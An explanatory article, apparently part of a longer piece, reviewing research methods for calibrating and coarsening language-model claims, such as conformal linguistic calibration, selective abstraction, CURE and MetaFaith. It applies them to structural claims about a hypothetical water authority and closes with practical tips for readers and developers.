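In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) treat a claim as the set of possibilities it leaves open. The answer "1879" leaves 365 days open, while "I don't know" leaves everything open. They drew 100 answers to each question from a small Llama 3 model and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added the others in order of similarity and had GPT-4o write a claim to cover the growing set. If the most common date for Brexit was 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. This works for years because some are closer together than others, but it is less clear which division is closest to the inspections division.

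To use the method, a developer sets a maximum error rate, then uses questions with known answers to choose how much of the model's sampled output each claim must cover. This guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the error rate on similar questions will stay below the maximum. In tests on two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range.

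However, the guarantee applies to all questions together. The researchers gave both halves of SimpleQA the same mix of people, numbers, dates and other answers, but used one threshold for all of them. Accuracy could therefore be good on average but poor on structural claims. A separate threshold for each type would fix this, if there were enough checked claims of each type.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a claim remains useful. The researchers trained a model to rewrite claims from biographies. When they asked for moderate confidence, it shortened one man's birth date to the year. When they asked for higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

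*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes selective abstraction, a method in which a model edits its own answer. The model splits the answer into atomic claims, rates its confidence in each and writes a series of less specific versions of the doubtful ones. It then keeps the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold, or drops the claim if none does. Across five models and two sets of long answers, this improved the trade-off between errors and lost information by up to 35.61% on a summary measure, compared with deleting doubtful claims. The paper also gives a way to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability.

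In one of their examples, Google's chatbot Bard said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. The less specific claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true. Coarsening can therefore work for claims that aren't about dates or quantities, at least when only a word or two is in doubt.

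*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps each claim, replaces it with one coarser version or leaves it out, depending on how well the available evidence supports each version. On 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to 2,280 prompts, the method raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.7%. The paper's utility score gives 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported coarse version and −1 for an unsupported claim. It rose from 0.846 to 0.913.

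Most of that gain came from leaving claims out, which alone reached 0.902. The published totals imply that the full method left out 620 claims and made only about 260 coarser. Huang and colleagues list unsupported subtypes and relations among the errors they want to prevent, so they aim to cover category claims, but their main results combine all claim types. They describe their threshold as a conservative rule, not a full guarantee, because they chose and checked it on the same data.

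With Liu and Wang's method, CURE, the model drops claims below a chosen confidence rather than making them less specific, and prints a confidence figure beside each claim it keeps. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The model's confidence figures became better at separating true claims from false ones on two other sets of questions, but slightly worse on biographies, where expected calibration error also rose from 0.124 to 0.189. The researchers had to train for calibration and accuracy in separate stages because, when they rewarded both at once, about 95% of the confidence figures were above 0.9.

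CURE might also make a model too doubtful about structure, because the model learns its confidence from VeriScore, which can reject true claims that its web search fails to confirm. The target confidence is above 0.8 if the search supports a claim, about 0.5 if the search is inconclusive, and near 0 if it finds no support.

### Choosing the right shield

Shields such as "likely" suit every type of claim because they don't need a scale from fine to coarse. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes faithful uncertainty tuning, which trains models to choose shields that match how often their sampled answers agree. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, added a phrase from a fixed scale to each answer and fine-tuned the model on the results. On that scale, "possible" means 40–55%, "likely" 55–70% and "very likely" 80–90%.

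In the earlier example of 20 runs, 60% of the answers gave four divisions, so the model would call that number "likely". Only 25% gave exactly 3,000 employees, so the scale would rate that exact figure "unlikely". But 90% were within 10% of that figure, so "roughly 3,000" would be "very likely". Adding an approximator such as "roughly" can therefore justify a stronger shield such as "very likely".

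The researchers scored the match between wording and confidence from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. On the PopQA question set, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Without this training, asking the model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. Training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three datasets. The trained model also wrote some odd sentences, such as one calling its own answer, that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*, "unlikely". At least 98% of the answers contained only one claim, so the study doesn't show whether the model could put the right shield on each claim in the Velmark answer.

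*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changed only the prompt. A language model wrote instructions telling another model to reflect on its confidence and express it in words. In tests on 14 models and ten datasets, these instructions improved the match between wording and internal confidence by up to 61%. The score for this match covers each assertion separately, so it could show that an answer hedges a date but states a category too confidently. Human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. The researchers also found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make the wording less faithful to the model's internal confidence.

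Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead. If all the sampled answers give the same wrong number of divisions, a model that reports its confidence faithfully will say it is "certain". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, correct for this with questions whose answers are known. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate to match past accuracy and rewrite the answer with suitable hedges. This improved calibration by up to 58% across five models and three sets of questions. They also treat each phrase as a range of possible readings, because one person may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 80%. But language models supplied those readings, so the ranges may not match how people read the phrases.

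*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, the source of the earlier figures for GPT-4o, combines psychological studies in which people rated 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The table compares these human ratings with the GPT-4o figures.

| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
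| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

The values for GPT-4o come from its record of right and wrong answers, not from asking it what the phrases mean. They are rough. The same method gives "likely" a value of zero, probably because there were too few examples. Still, a reader would trust GPT-4o's "very likely" too much and its "I think" slightly too little. Printing a percentage beside each claim, as CURE does, avoids the ambiguity of these phrases, but the percentage can still be wrong.

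### Which types of claim the tests covered

| Method | Claims in the tests |
|---|---|
| GRANOLA and DRAG | Places, and relations such as author, owner and spouse |
| Ellinger and Groh | Dates and places, then relations and general factual questions |
| Conformal linguistic calibration | Short answers such as people, numbers and dates, and claims from biographies |
| Selective abstraction, specificity control and CURE | Mixed claims from long answers |
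| Faithful uncertainty tuning | Short factual answers, such as who directed a film |
| MetaFaith | Questions on general facts, mathematics, science and common sense |

None of these tests appears to single out claims about how an organisation works. The relations come closest, because "Who owns it?" resembles "Who does it report to?". The long answers probably also include some structural claims.

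### What a coarser structural claim looks like

A coarser version of a claim is safe only if it is true whenever the original is. For dates, a calendar is enough to check this, since anyone born on March 10, 1879 was born in 1879. For places, Ellinger and Groh looked up each city's region and country in Wikidata. For reporting lines, the check requires the organisation chart, which the model may also have wrong. For example, "The laboratories report to the inspections division" implies "The laboratories report to one of the technical divisions" only if inspections is a technical division.

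Some coarser versions avoid this problem:

| Original claim | Coarser | Coarser still |
|---|---|---|
| It has four divisions | It has three to five divisions | It has several divisions |
| The laboratories report to the inspections division | They report to either inspections or licensing | They report to one of the divisions |
| It is a regulatory agency | It is a public body | It is an organisation |
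| It merged with the Coastal Board | It merged with another body | No mention of a merger |

The number of divisions does have a scale. In the example of 20 runs, no single number appears in as many as 16 answers, but the range "three to five" covers all 20 and includes the true number, five.

Ellinger and Groh's formula can score that range. If an agency is equally likely to have any number of divisions from one to ten, a correct exact number scores 1 and a correct three-number range scores log(10/3) / log(10) = 0.52. If the model is 60% sure of "four", stating it has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it is 95% sure of "three to five", the range has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.45. The model should give the range unless it is more than about 72% sure of "four".

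An answer such as "either inspections or licensing" doesn't need a scale. If nine of 20 answers named inspections, seven licensing and four enforcement, the pair would reach the cut-off of 16. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that such alternatives can be useful, but their scoring can't handle them, so it isn't yet known how well models could learn to give them.

Existence claims are the hardest to coarsen. "It merged with another body" is safer than naming the Coastal Board, but it is still false if there was no merger. A shield is more useful here, as long as the merger has a sentence of its own and isn't just assumed in another claim. A more careful version of the whole answer might read:

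> The Velmark Water Authority is a public body, probably a regulatory agency, that dates from around 1974. It has roughly 3,000 employees and three to five divisions. It may have merged with the Coastal Board, but I'm not sure. Its laboratories probably report to either the inspections or the licensing division.

### What readers and developers can do now

A reader can ask a chatbot to rate each structural claim separately. A single rating for the whole answer would mix the category, which may be safe, with the reporting line, which may not be. The request could be:

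> List every claim in your answer about what kind of body this is, what parts it has, who reports to whom and what has happened to it. Include anything you assumed in the answer. Write each claim as its own sentence and give the probability that it is true.

Because stated confidence is often too high, the ratings are more useful for deciding what to check first than as literal probabilities. It also helps to ask a narrow question, such as which division the laboratories report to, in several new conversations. If the answers differ, none of them is reliable, but even matching answers could all be wrong, as Gemma's were about Urey, so an important claim needs a source. It is also better to ask "Has the authority ever merged with another body?" than "When did the merger happen?", because the second question assumes there was a merger.

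Prompting a model to give less detail is less dependable. Ellinger and Groh prompted models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details, and to say "I don't know" if they were unsure of that too. This raised Gemma's score on places from 19.2 to 33.0, a better score than training achieved. But it hardly changed Qwen's scores, and it lowered Ministral's score on places from −12.0 to −25.2. When Jiang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to make its claims less specific, it often just replaced names with "someone" or "something".

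Developers can automate the repeated questions and build less specific claims from what the answers have in common. The step that extracts claims should also identify assumptions, such as that the merger happened, and the system should check these first because other claims depend on them. If the merger is doubtful, the system must also remove the phrase "since the merger".

Developers should also set and test a confidence threshold for each type of claim. Huang and colleagues require 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the claims they keep lack support. To meet that standard for claims about reporting lines alone, a developer would need to check at least 29 examples if all of them had support, or a little over 100 if 5% lacked it. A developer could check that many by hand for each main type of claim.
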